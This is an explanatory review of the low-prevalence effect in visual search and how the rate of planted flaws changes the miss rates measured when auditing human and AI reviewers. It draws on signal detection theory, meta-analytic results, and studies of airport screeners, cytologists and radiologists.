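# The low-prevalence effect and how the rate of planted flaws changes measured miss rates

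## What planted-flaw audits measure, and the problem of rare flaws

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for something to miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists have studied it mainly in visual search, where the target might be a knife in a suitcase or a tumour on a mammogram. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases that contain a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

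A common way to estimate how many errors a reviewer misses is to hide known errors in the material under review and count how many the reviewer catches. These planted flaws are also called seeded errors or probes. The low-prevalence effect matters here because planting makes errors more common. If reviewers do better when there is more to find, the audit will show a lower miss rate than the reviewer has in ordinary work.

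Operators of early air-defence radar watched for artificial aircraft among the real ones, which kept them alert and let supervisors measure their performance. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM applied the idea to software. Testers search a program seeded with known bugs, and the share they find is used to estimate how many real bugs they missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, an airport system that inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below the standard have to go back for training. Researchers have recently used the method to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology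 papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate without planting

A reviewer can mistakenly flag a sound item or pass a flawed one. The first mistake is fairly easy to discover, because the flagged items form a short list that somebody can check by hand. The second leaves no trace, because the reviewer's records show the same verdict for every item that passed.

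This asymmetry affects how researchers test automatic checkers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, annotators took 60 papers in which an AI checker had flagged 316 possible mistakes and judged whether each flag was right. This showed how reliable the flags were, but not how many mistakes the checker had overlooked, so the researchers also inserted 90 errors into 15 papers. Where researchers can't plant flaws, they may be unable to measure the miss rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives estimates of how often two AI-text detectors wrongly flag human writing, but not of how often they overlook AI writing, because the researchers didn't know which applicants had used AI.

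Reviewing passed outputs a second time is a limited alternative to planting flaws, because few missed flaws turn up when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 AI outputs are flawed, and a reviewer misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 1.3% of the sound outputs (about 129). The reviewer has flagged 159 outputs and passed 9,841, of which roughly one in 490 is flawed. An auditor who rereads a random 500 of the passed outputs should expect to find about one missed flaw, far too few to estimate a rate. The low-prevalence effect is also worse for the auditor than for the first reviewer, since flaws are rarer among the passed outputs than in the original batch. Knowing which cases later proved positive doesn't settle the miss rate either. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, note that researchers who reread old mammograms of women later diagnosed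 with cancer have put the miss rate anywhere from 10% to 35%, and that the verdict depends partly on whether the rereader knows about the later diagnosis.

Planting avoids all this because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. In the protocol from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which concerns AI judgment in science, the tester establishes the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces exactly one known change. The tester can then check whatever the reviewer says about the altered copy against the known answer.

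### A worked example

Suppose the auditor now plants flaws in 500 of the sound outputs in the batch. The reviewer, who does not know which outputs the auditor has altered, flags 400 of the 500 and passes the other 100. The reviewer also flags 473 outputs that turn out on inspection to be sound. The table lists the terms used in such an audit, with their values for this example.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
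|---|---|---|
| Natural prevalence | Share of items with a flaw before anyone plants any | 50 of 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Planting rate | Share of reviewed items that carry a planted flaw | 500 of 10,000 = 5% |
| Experienced prevalence | Share of flawed items that the reviewer meets, natural and planted together | 550 of 10,000 = 5.5% |
| Miss rate | Share of flawed items that the reviewer passes as sound | 100 of 500 planted = 20% |
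| False alarm rate | Share of sound items that the reviewer flags as flawed | 473 of 9,450 = 5% |

The example assumes that the auditor can pick out 500 sound outputs, but a real auditor wouldn't know which ones are sound. She would plant flaws in 500 outputs chosen at random, and two or three of those would already contain a natural flaw. She would also know only that 9,500 outputs carry no planted flaw, not that 9,450 of them are sound. When natural flaws are this rare, neither difference matters much (473 is about 5% of both 9,450 and 9,500).

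The auditor can then use the miss rate, as Mills did, to estimate how many natural flaws the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted flaws and, in the same batch, 40 natural ones, then the batch probably held about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 natural flaws, of which about ten were missed. Because the reviewer met both kinds of flaw under the same conditions, the estimate is sound for this batch, provided that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to catch.

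The auditor makes a mistake if she applies the 20% miss rate to work without planted flaws. Suppose the next month's 10,000 outputs also contain 50 flaws of their own, but she plants none, so the reviewer meets flaws at a rate of 0.5% instead of 5.5%. If the miss rate rises to 40%, the reviewer catches 30 flaws. The auditor divides 30 by 0.8, gets about 38, and concludes that the AI system has improved and that only eight flaws escaped. In fact 20 escaped and the system is no better than before. She has mistaken the reviewer's extra misses for an improvement in the AI.

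A miss rate measured at a flaw rate of 5.5% may not hold at 0.5%. The 40% above is an invented number, but the concern has experimental support. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported "disturbingly inaccurate performance" when they made targets rare in an artificial baggage search. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more when the experimenter truthfully told it that errors were more frequent.

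### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's miss rate can rise for two reasons, which call for different responses. The reviewer may have become worse at telling flawed items from sound ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but be more reluctant to call an item flawed. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Reading an output leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for flawed outputs than for sound ones. But some flawed outputs read smoothly, and occasionally a sound one looks bad because it contains an odd phrase or a surprising figure. A plot of how often each degree of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the one for flawed outputs further to the right. In the overlap, the reviewer can't tell from suspicion alone whether an output is flawed, so they have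 to choose a cutoff, flag everything that looks more suspicious than that, and pass the rest. Flawed outputs below the cutoff are misses, and sound outputs above it are false alarms.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves, also in standard deviations. A positive c means that the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before saying "flawed", which increases misses and reduces false alarms. A negative c means the reverse.

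An auditor can work out both quantities from two observed rates, the false alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags (1 minus the miss rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16, and any spreadsheet can compute it (NORM.S.INV in Excel). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give both formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* and warn that some authors omit the minus sign in the second, which swaps the meaning of positive and negative values.

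In the worked example the hit rate is 0.80 and the false alarm rate is 0.05, which give z values of 0.84 and −1.64. So d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c is −½ (0.84 − 1.64) = 0.40, a moderately strict cutoff. If the curves stay where they are and the cutoff becomes stricter, with a c of about 1, the hit rate drops to 0.60 and the false alarm rate to 0.013. These are the rates of the reviewer who missed 20 of the 50 natural flaws. The miss rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, even though the reviewer's ability to tell a flawed output from a sound one has not changed.

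People who are equally good at telling two things apart can also have different miss rates. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary participants in a face-memory test. The first recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, yet the first misses 16% of the old faces and the second 2%. A third participant with the same d′ and a strict cutoff (c = 1) would miss half of them, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. A manager who ranked three such reviewers by miss rate alone would be ranking them by how readily they say yes.

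A catch rate alone is therefore not enough for an audit. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this criticism of vigilance research, where experimenters long took a falling detection rate as proof of failing attention, although a stricter criterion produces the same fall. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes, so a remedy for tired eyes would not address the usual cause. Litvak acknowledges that his benchmark has the same gap because he did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors may be better at telling errors from correct material than the one that caught 30, or it may just flag more.

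*EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, giving a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. Their 56% miss rate therefore reflects both modest discrimination and a fairly strict cutoff. About a quarter of their judgments (312 of 1,272) concerned planted errors, a far higher prevalence than most working reviewers encounter.

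The two formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that an auditor cannot test this with yes-or-no verdicts and would need graded confidence ratings. If the assumption fails, d′ changes when the cutoff moves. The formulas also break down when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often in small audits. The remedy that Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of flawed items and to the number of sound items. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted flaws then gets a hit rate of 20.5 ÷ 21, or 0.976.

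### Too easy, or too frequent

The miss rate from a planted-flaw audit can mislead partly because planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were off by two points on the rating scale, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, found that almost every system caught blatant errors at a higher rate than subtle ones. An auditor can therefore get very different miss rates from the same reviewer by making the flaws more or less obvious. The programmer Gerald Weinberg, an early advocate of planting bugs, conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as a radar system could imitate an aircraft. Litvak says he does not know how his planted errors compare with those in real papers.

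The second reason is that reviewers see flaws more often in an audit than in everyday work. Even if no expert could tell the planted flaws from natural ones, the auditor could still get the wrong miss rate for everyday work because of the low-prevalence effect.

Evans and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of prevalence on missed cancers. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. None of the radiologists reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half with cancer, in one sitting. The practice had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, and the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The images were identical, so difficulty cannot explain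 the gap.

The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Applying the formulas above to the published rates gives a c of about −0.3 in the laboratory and about 0.2 in the clinic, as a stricter cutoff would predict, but d′ also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.4. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the setting, though these pooled figures come from a small set of cases and are weak evidence. Planting cases in the clinic had raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, a change that Evans and colleagues judged too small to matter.

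## How much more people miss when targets are rare

Modern research on the effect began with an artificial baggage search that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. Each display showed overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag, and observers decided whether any of the objects was a tool. They could look for as long as they wanted and were told after each answer whether they were right. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

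At a target rate of 1%, a thousand displays contain only ten targets, so a few unlucky misses could distort the result. But in a longer run of 4,000 trials at 1%, observers still missed 41% of the targets, compared with 11% when targets appeared in 34% of displays. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets that appeared in 44%, 10% and 1% of displays. Observers found targets often, yet they missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the less common ones and 52% of the rarest, so losing interest from rarely finding anything doesn't fully explain the effect. An auditor who plants many flaws of one kind therefore can't assume that reviewers will become better at catching a different kind that remains rare.

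These results are not unusual for untrained people. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

Psychologists already knew that rarity causes misses in vigilance experiments, in which people watch or listen for an occasional odd stimulus. Colquhoun and Baddeley varied how often the signal occurred in such experiments in the 1960s, and Caruso and colleagues describe the outcome as a change in criterion alone. But the signals in these experiments are brief, so a person whose attention wanders for a moment loses the chance to respond. In screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. Most reviewers of documents, code or AI outputs can also look again.

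### When observers can take back an answer

Fleck and Mitroff challenged the 2005 result most directly in their 2007 paper, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that observers often notice a rare target just after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. Twenty young adults searched arrays of 3 to 18 pictures for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each saw 200 displays at a target rate of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The experimenters gave no feedback on answers, but before each set of 200 displays they announced whether targets would be frequent or rare. Half of the observers could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer.

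The table gives the results and, for the observers without the correction key, d′ and c calculated with the formulas in the previous section.

| | Target in 50% of displays | Target in 10% | Target in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key: missed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| No correction key: false alarms | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| No correction key: d′ | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| No correction key: c | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
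| Correction key: missed at first | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key: missed after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Without the key, observers' miss rate was three times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Their d′ hardly changed, while c rose by about 0.4 with each fivefold drop in prevalence. The d′ values were this steady partly by luck, because the three false alarm rates come from about seven, four and six false alarms across all ten observers. Still, signal detection theory predicts a steady d′ and a rising c when people only become more reluctant to say "present".

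With the key, observers corrected most of their extra misses, and about 94% of all corrections were of misses. Observers without the key responded 161 milliseconds more slowly on the trial after they missed a rare target, although nobody had told them about the miss, which also suggests that people often knew they had made a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence mainly produces hasty keypresses, and that it might be safe to raise the number of targets in laboratory studies of rare-target search. If that were true of reviewers in general, an auditor could plant any number of flaws without distorting the miss rate.

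There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The correction group had only ten people, and each was shown 20 targets in the rare block. Their corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. That increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but a test on so few people can't rule out a real one. The task was also unusually quick and uncluttered, with separate pictures on a white background and an average response time under three seconds. Wolfe's laboratory replied in 2009 with three experiments that used realistic X-ray images of luggage, and the prevalence effect persisted even though observers could correct their answers.

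Hasty keypresses should matter even less in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses explain the misses of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day. Someone who reads an AI-written report for several minutes before approving it works more like a radiologist than like an observer who presses a key every three seconds. The correction experiment is therefore little reason for an auditor of such work to ignore prevalence.

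### The average effect across studies

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low-prevalence condition, where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays, with a medium-prevalence condition, where targets appeared in 40% to 60%. For each comparison, the researchers calculated how much the criterion and sensitivity differed between the two conditions.

They expressed these differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals, with a small correction for small samples. This lets researchers pool experiments that used very different displays. For the criterion, the average g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The calculation subtracts the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, so the negative sign means that people demanded more evidence when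 targets were rare. Psychologists conventionally call a g of 0.8 large. If criteria follow a bell curve, a g of 1.80 means that about 96% of people searching for rare targets are stricter than the average person searching for targets of medium prevalence.

An auditor can't read a miss rate directly off the pooled g of 1.80, because g is measured in standard deviations of the criterion among the people in a study, and c has a different unit. The reviewer in the worked example had a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.40, and missed 20% of the planted flaws. If reviewers' criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations would add 0.54 to c and raise the miss rate to about 38%. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the same g would add only 0.27, and the miss rate would be about 28%. To use the pooled result, an auditor needs to know how much her own reviewers' criteria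 differ.

The average g for sensitivity was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no change. Individual studies vary a good deal around this average. Caruso and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study would fall. The interval for sensitivity is −0.66 to 0.92, so a single study could easily find that people became worse or better at telling targets from other items. The interval for the criterion is −3.50 to −0.10, so a new group of searchers will almost certainly become stricter when targets are rare, but the shift could be negligible or twice the average.

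#### What makes the effect larger

Caruso and colleagues then used 24 regression models to look for study features associated with larger shifts, and two gave a significant result. Studies that gave observers feedback after every trial on whether they were right had larger criterion shifts than studies without feedback, by a difference in g of 0.97, or nearly one standard deviation (b = −0.97, with a confidence interval from −1.86 to −0.08). The interval is wide, and its upper end is close to zero. Experiments that directly varied feedback also support the finding. In one of them, reported in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found more misses at low prevalence with feedback and no reliable change without it. Summary feedback at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for it came from one publication.

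Many reviewers never learn whether an item they passed was flawed, so experiments that give constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for them. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and observers without a correction key still missed 31% of rare targets, up from 10% when targets were common. Fleck and Mitroff did tell observers how rare the targets would be, though, which may have had a similar influence.

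The second significant result was that the criterion shift grew by 0.054 for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. These differences ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the predicted shift is about 1.2 standard deviations larger at the widest gap than at the narrowest.

With 24 models and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results. Earlier experiments supported both of the significant results found here, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the exact coefficients are not very reliable.

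The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable effect of time limits or of the kind of image (medical images, baggage, objects, shapes or letters), although they had too little data on simple shapes to judge that category. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz in 2017, covering 37 effects from 13 publications, had found a weaker shift for simulated baggage and a stronger one for shapes. The letter tasks in the newer analysis, such as finding a T among Ls, are visual searches, so they provide no direct evidence about reading.

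#### How far to trust the average

The average is probably too large. In a plot of study results against precision, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should lie close to it. Here the small studies lay mostly on one side, with more extreme shifts than the large ones. Egger's test, which checks for this asymmetry, was significant for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for sensitivity. One explanation is that small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues prefer the explanation that small and large studies differed in their tasks. They add that a few missing null results could hardly reverse an average this large, which supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

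Missing data add to the uncertainty. Roughly 140 effects met the inclusion criteria, but the researchers could use fewer than half because the original reports left out the necessary figures. They also included only peer-reviewed publications in English. However, many experiments tested the same people at both rates, and where a report didn't give the correlation between the two conditions, the researchers treated the conditions as separate groups, which they say makes the effect look smaller.

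Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis fell between 2% and 5%. Few were above 10%, and the inclusion criteria excluded anything below 1%. An auditor who plants flaws in 5% of items is in the range with the most evidence, but if only 0.5% of her items are naturally flawed, the meta-analysis doesn't cover the rate she most wants to know about. Every comparison in it is between a low rate and one near 50%, whereas an audit compares two low rates.

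### Flaw rates below 1%

Laboratory studies rarely test target prevalence below 1% because each participant would need thousands of trials to see enough targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden objects. An item that appears in 0.1% of 20 million bags appears 20,000 times, which is enough for a stable detection rate.

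Players were looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The sample was far larger than a laboratory could collect, though published accounts disagree on its size. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a press release from Duke University, gives 20 million bag searches between December 2012 and March 2013, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million trials.

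Half of the bags contained something illegal, so targets as a whole were common. As in the mixed experiment of 2005, the miss rate depended on how often each particular item appeared. The same applies to real screening. Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science that cancer may be present in 1% of mammograms while any single sign of it is much rarer. In the journal article, Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue that can indicate cancer and that appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. An auditor who knows that 2% of outputs contain some error should expect each specific type of error, such as an invented citation or a wrong unit, to be rarer still.

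The relation between frequency and detection was logarithmic, so detection dropped by the same number of percentage points every time frequency fell tenfold, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection among items (adjusted R² = 0.92).

This differs from the straight line that Caruso and colleagues fitted, in which every percentage point of prevalence has the same effect, and the two would lead an auditor to very different conclusions. In the worked example, experienced prevalence falls from 5.5% in the audit to 0.5% in ordinary work. On the straight line, that five-point drop raises c by 5 × 0.054, or 0.27 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among reviewers is 0.3, c would rise by about 0.08 and the miss rate from 20% to about 22%, a change an auditor could ignore.

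Under a logarithmic relation, the same change counts as an elevenfold fall. Fleck and Mitroff's figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. In their task, c rose by about 0.4 with each fivefold fall in prevalence, from 50% to 10% and again from 10% to 2%. An elevenfold fall is about one and a half such steps, so c would rise by about 0.6 and the reviewer would miss about 40% of the flaws, twice the rate in the audit.

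A logarithmic relationship seems more plausible. It fits the game data and the steady steps in c in Fleck and Mitroff's results. With Wolfe and colleagues' mixed targets, observers missed 25% of the targets that appeared in 10% of displays and 52% of those that appeared in 1%, a much larger difference than a straight line would predict over nine percentage points. Caruso and colleagues had few comparisons outside the 2% to 5% range, so their data were poorly suited to distinguishing a line from a curve.

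Neither calculation predicts how much a reviewer of text would miss. The 40% figure comes from ten people who looked for tools in pictures, and it extrapolates to a target rate they never experienced. The game study compared different items that appeared at different rates, rather than the same item at two rates. If the rare items were also harder to recognise, difficulty would explain some of the gap between 27% and 92%. The players were also ordinary people using a phone, for whom missing a stick of dynamite had no consequences.

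### Screeners, cytologists and radiologists

Studies of several occupations suggest that professionals do not resist the effect much, even though they have training and know that a miss can be serious.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested newly qualified officers at American airports. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth, where they were plentiful. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over into the fifth. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but because the set with many threats always came fourth, part of the improvement could be practice, which would also explain why it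 lasted.

In 2011, Evans and other researchers studied cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease, and found that the prevalence of abnormal cases influences error rates in cervical cancer screening. Evans and colleagues cite the study as evidence that prevalence affects experts in their own field, and Caruso and colleagues included it in their pooled analysis.

The evidence for radiologists is mixed. The best-known negative result comes from a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and others, which found that prevalence did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The AUC equals the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

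Gur's 2003 study measured radiologists' accuracy by AUC, which covers all cutoffs at once and so stays the same when a reader merely becomes stricter. Fleck and Mitroff took the study as evidence that prevalence does not affect accuracy, but a radiologist could miss twice as many cancers at low prevalence, raise far fewer false alarms, and have the same AUC. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way that Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in criterion. The 2003 study is therefore good evidence that rarity leaves radiologists' ability intact, and it agrees with the pooled result for sensitivity. It does not show that an auditor's measured miss rate would stay the same, because a miss rate depends on the cutoff.

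In the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, the miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Six radiologists took part in both halves of the study and made 41% of the clinic readings. The pattern was the same when the clinic data included only their readings, and when the laboratory data excluded cases that the radiologist had already seen.

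Evans and colleagues answer the objection that the change of setting produced the gap by arguing that motivation should have worked against their result, since radiologists have more reason to be careful when they believe a patient's health depends on it. This is persuasive about motivation, but a test session of about three hours could still have made the radiologists more willing to call a case abnormal.

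The researchers explain that a cleaner experiment would be hard to run. Radiologists would notice at once if cancers made up even 10% of a screening clinic's cases. Reproducing a rate near 1% in the laboratory would require each radiologist to read thousands of normal mammograms.

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe warned against treating 30% as the hospital's miss rate, because the team had chosen the cases for the study, including some cancers from mammograms that another radiologist had originally read as normal. He estimated that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. The study's own figures give a slightly higher share, 60%, because radiologists missed 30% of the study's cancers in the hospital and 12% in the laboratory. Both estimates assume that prevalence caused the whole difference, so they are better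 read as upper limits.

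## Why rare targets are missed

Rarity raises the miss rate of novices and professionals alike, but a miss rate doesn't show why people missed the target. Psychologists have proposed four causes. People may demand more evidence before they accept an item as a target, stop searching sooner, or attend less readily to things that look like the rare target. They may also press "absent" out of habit, as Fleck and Mitroff suspected. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) traces the idea of early quitting to the 2005 baggage search and the idea of a stricter criterion to a 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues.

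An auditor needs to know which cause is at work because the remedies differ. For example, asking a reviewer to flag doubtful items more readily won't help with a paragraph the reviewer never read. The causes also have different effects, and the table shows what each should do on its own as targets become rarer.

| Proposed cause | Misses | False alarms | Time before answering "absent" | Time to find a target |
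|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion for each inspected item | More | Fewer | About the same | Same or slightly longer |
| Lower quitting threshold | More | Slightly fewer | Shorter | About the same |
| Weaker guidance of attention | More | About the same | About the same | Longer |
| Habitual "no" key presses | More | About the same | Shorter | About the same |

Quitting sooner reduces false alarms a little because someone who looks at fewer items has fewer chances to mistake one for a target.

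### Habitual "no" answers

When Fleck and Mitroff let observers take back an answer, the observers corrected most of their extra misses, so hasty key presses clearly cause some misses in quick, simple searches. This explanation assumes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" get faster at it and start to answer before finishing the search. If so, people should also press "present" too quickly when almost every display contains a target.

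Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as a habit of pressing "present" would predict. But observers answered "present" no faster than usual and took far longer to answer "absent", whereas people hurrying through a repetitive task would have speeded up. The observers seem to have become reluctant to conclude that a bag held no target.

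Wolfe and colleagues tried slowing observers down in their 2007 experiments, but the prevalence effect remained. Habit could still matter where people approve short AI outputs with one click every few seconds.

### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

In their second experiment, which separated the criterion from the decision to stop, Wolfe and Van Wert changed prevalence gradually in a wave instead of comparing blocks of trials. According to *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), prevalence fell from 1 to 0 over 500 trials and rose back to 1 over the next 500, and the experimenters calculated performance for every 50 trials.

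The miss rate, the criterion and the time observers took to answer "absent" followed the wave in prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to find a target did not. The measures that followed the wave lagged behind it, so observers behaved differently at the same prevalence depending on whether it was falling or rising. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from the size of the lag that people judge prevalence by roughly their last four dozen trials.

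They explained the results with a model that contains two thresholds. A search proceeds as follows:

1. The observer picks an item in the display. Attention tends to go first to items that resemble the target.
2. The observer weighs the evidence that this item is a target. If the evidence exceeds the criterion, the observer answers "present" and the search ends.
3. If it doesn't, an internal signal to give up grows a little. Once that signal reaches the quitting threshold, the observer answers "absent".
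4. If the signal is still below the threshold, the observer picks another item and repeats the process.

When targets are rare, the criterion in step 2 rises and the quitting threshold in step 3 falls. Someone reading a report for errors might go through the same steps, with claims or paragraphs as the items. Wolfe and Van Wert rejected a simpler model, in which observers form one overall impression of the display and prevalence moves only the cutoff for that impression. That model predicts the changing criterion, but it doesn't explain why "absent" answers take less time when targets are rare.

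Ishibashi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 15 novices who searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Each bag held 18 objects, and after every answer they learned whether they were right. The experimenters didn't tell them the prevalence.

| | Target in 6% of bags | Target in 50% | Target in 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Time to answer "absent" | 1.18 seconds | 1.51 seconds | 2.73 seconds |

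Sensitivity (d′) was 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.6 to −0.3. But when prevalence dropped from 50% to 6%, misses more than doubled and false alarms did not change reliably. This fits early quitting better than a stricter criterion, which should also reduce false alarms, although false alarms may already have been too rare to fall much further.

Other evidence suggests that the two thresholds can change separately. In experiments by Lau and Huang, described by Ishibashi and colleagues, a background colour told observers whether a target was likely (50%) or unlikely (10%). The colour affected how long observers took to answer "absent", but their miss rate depended on how often targets had actually appeared. So searching for slightly less time doesn't always mean missing more. The criterion can also change quickly. In *Curing the prevalence effect in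 visual search*, observers relaxed it during short bursts of frequent targets and tightened it again just as fast.

#### What a steady d′ depends on

Wolfe and colleagues also claimed in 2007 that rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity. This claim depends on the d′ formula's assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide.

Researchers can check this by measuring the hit rate and false alarm rate at several levels of prevalence, converting both to z values, and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve in z-units. If only the cutoff moves, the points fall on a straight line whose slope equals the width of the non-target curve divided by the width of the target curve. A slope below 1 means that targets vary more than non-targets in how suspicious they look, which seems likely when some flaws are blatant and others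 subtle.

With a slope below 1, d′ appears to rise as the cutoff becomes stricter, even though the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. Suppose the slope is 0.6 for the reviewer in the worked example, who flagged 80% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones. If she tightens her cutoff until she flags only 1% of sound outputs, she will still flag 67% of flawed ones, and her calculated d′ will rise from 2.5 to 2.8. An auditor who assumes equal widths, and therefore a slope of 1, would expect her to flag only 56% of flawed outputs and would overestimate how many flaws she misses.

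Fleck and Mitroff's three conditions without a correction key fall on a line with a slope of almost exactly 1. But these conditions produced so few false alarms that the slope is weak evidence that the widths are equal, even in their simple task.

### Never looked at, or looked at and passed

A person can miss a target because they never looked at it or because they looked at it and judged it harmless. Eye-tracking can distinguish these two kinds of miss. Early quitting mostly produces the first kind, and a stricter criterion mostly produces the second.

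In *Exaggerated prevalence effect with the explicit prevalence information*, Zhang and Houpt (2020) had observers search 25 T-shaped items for a single symmetrical T, which was present in 10%, 35%, 65% or 90% of trials. Fifteen people provided usable eye data. Prevalence affected how many items they looked at before answering "absent" and how often they returned to an item, as expected if prevalence changes the quitting threshold. When targets were rare, they also looked longer at targets and more briefly at other items. This difference in viewing time suggests that rarity also affects how people judge each item.

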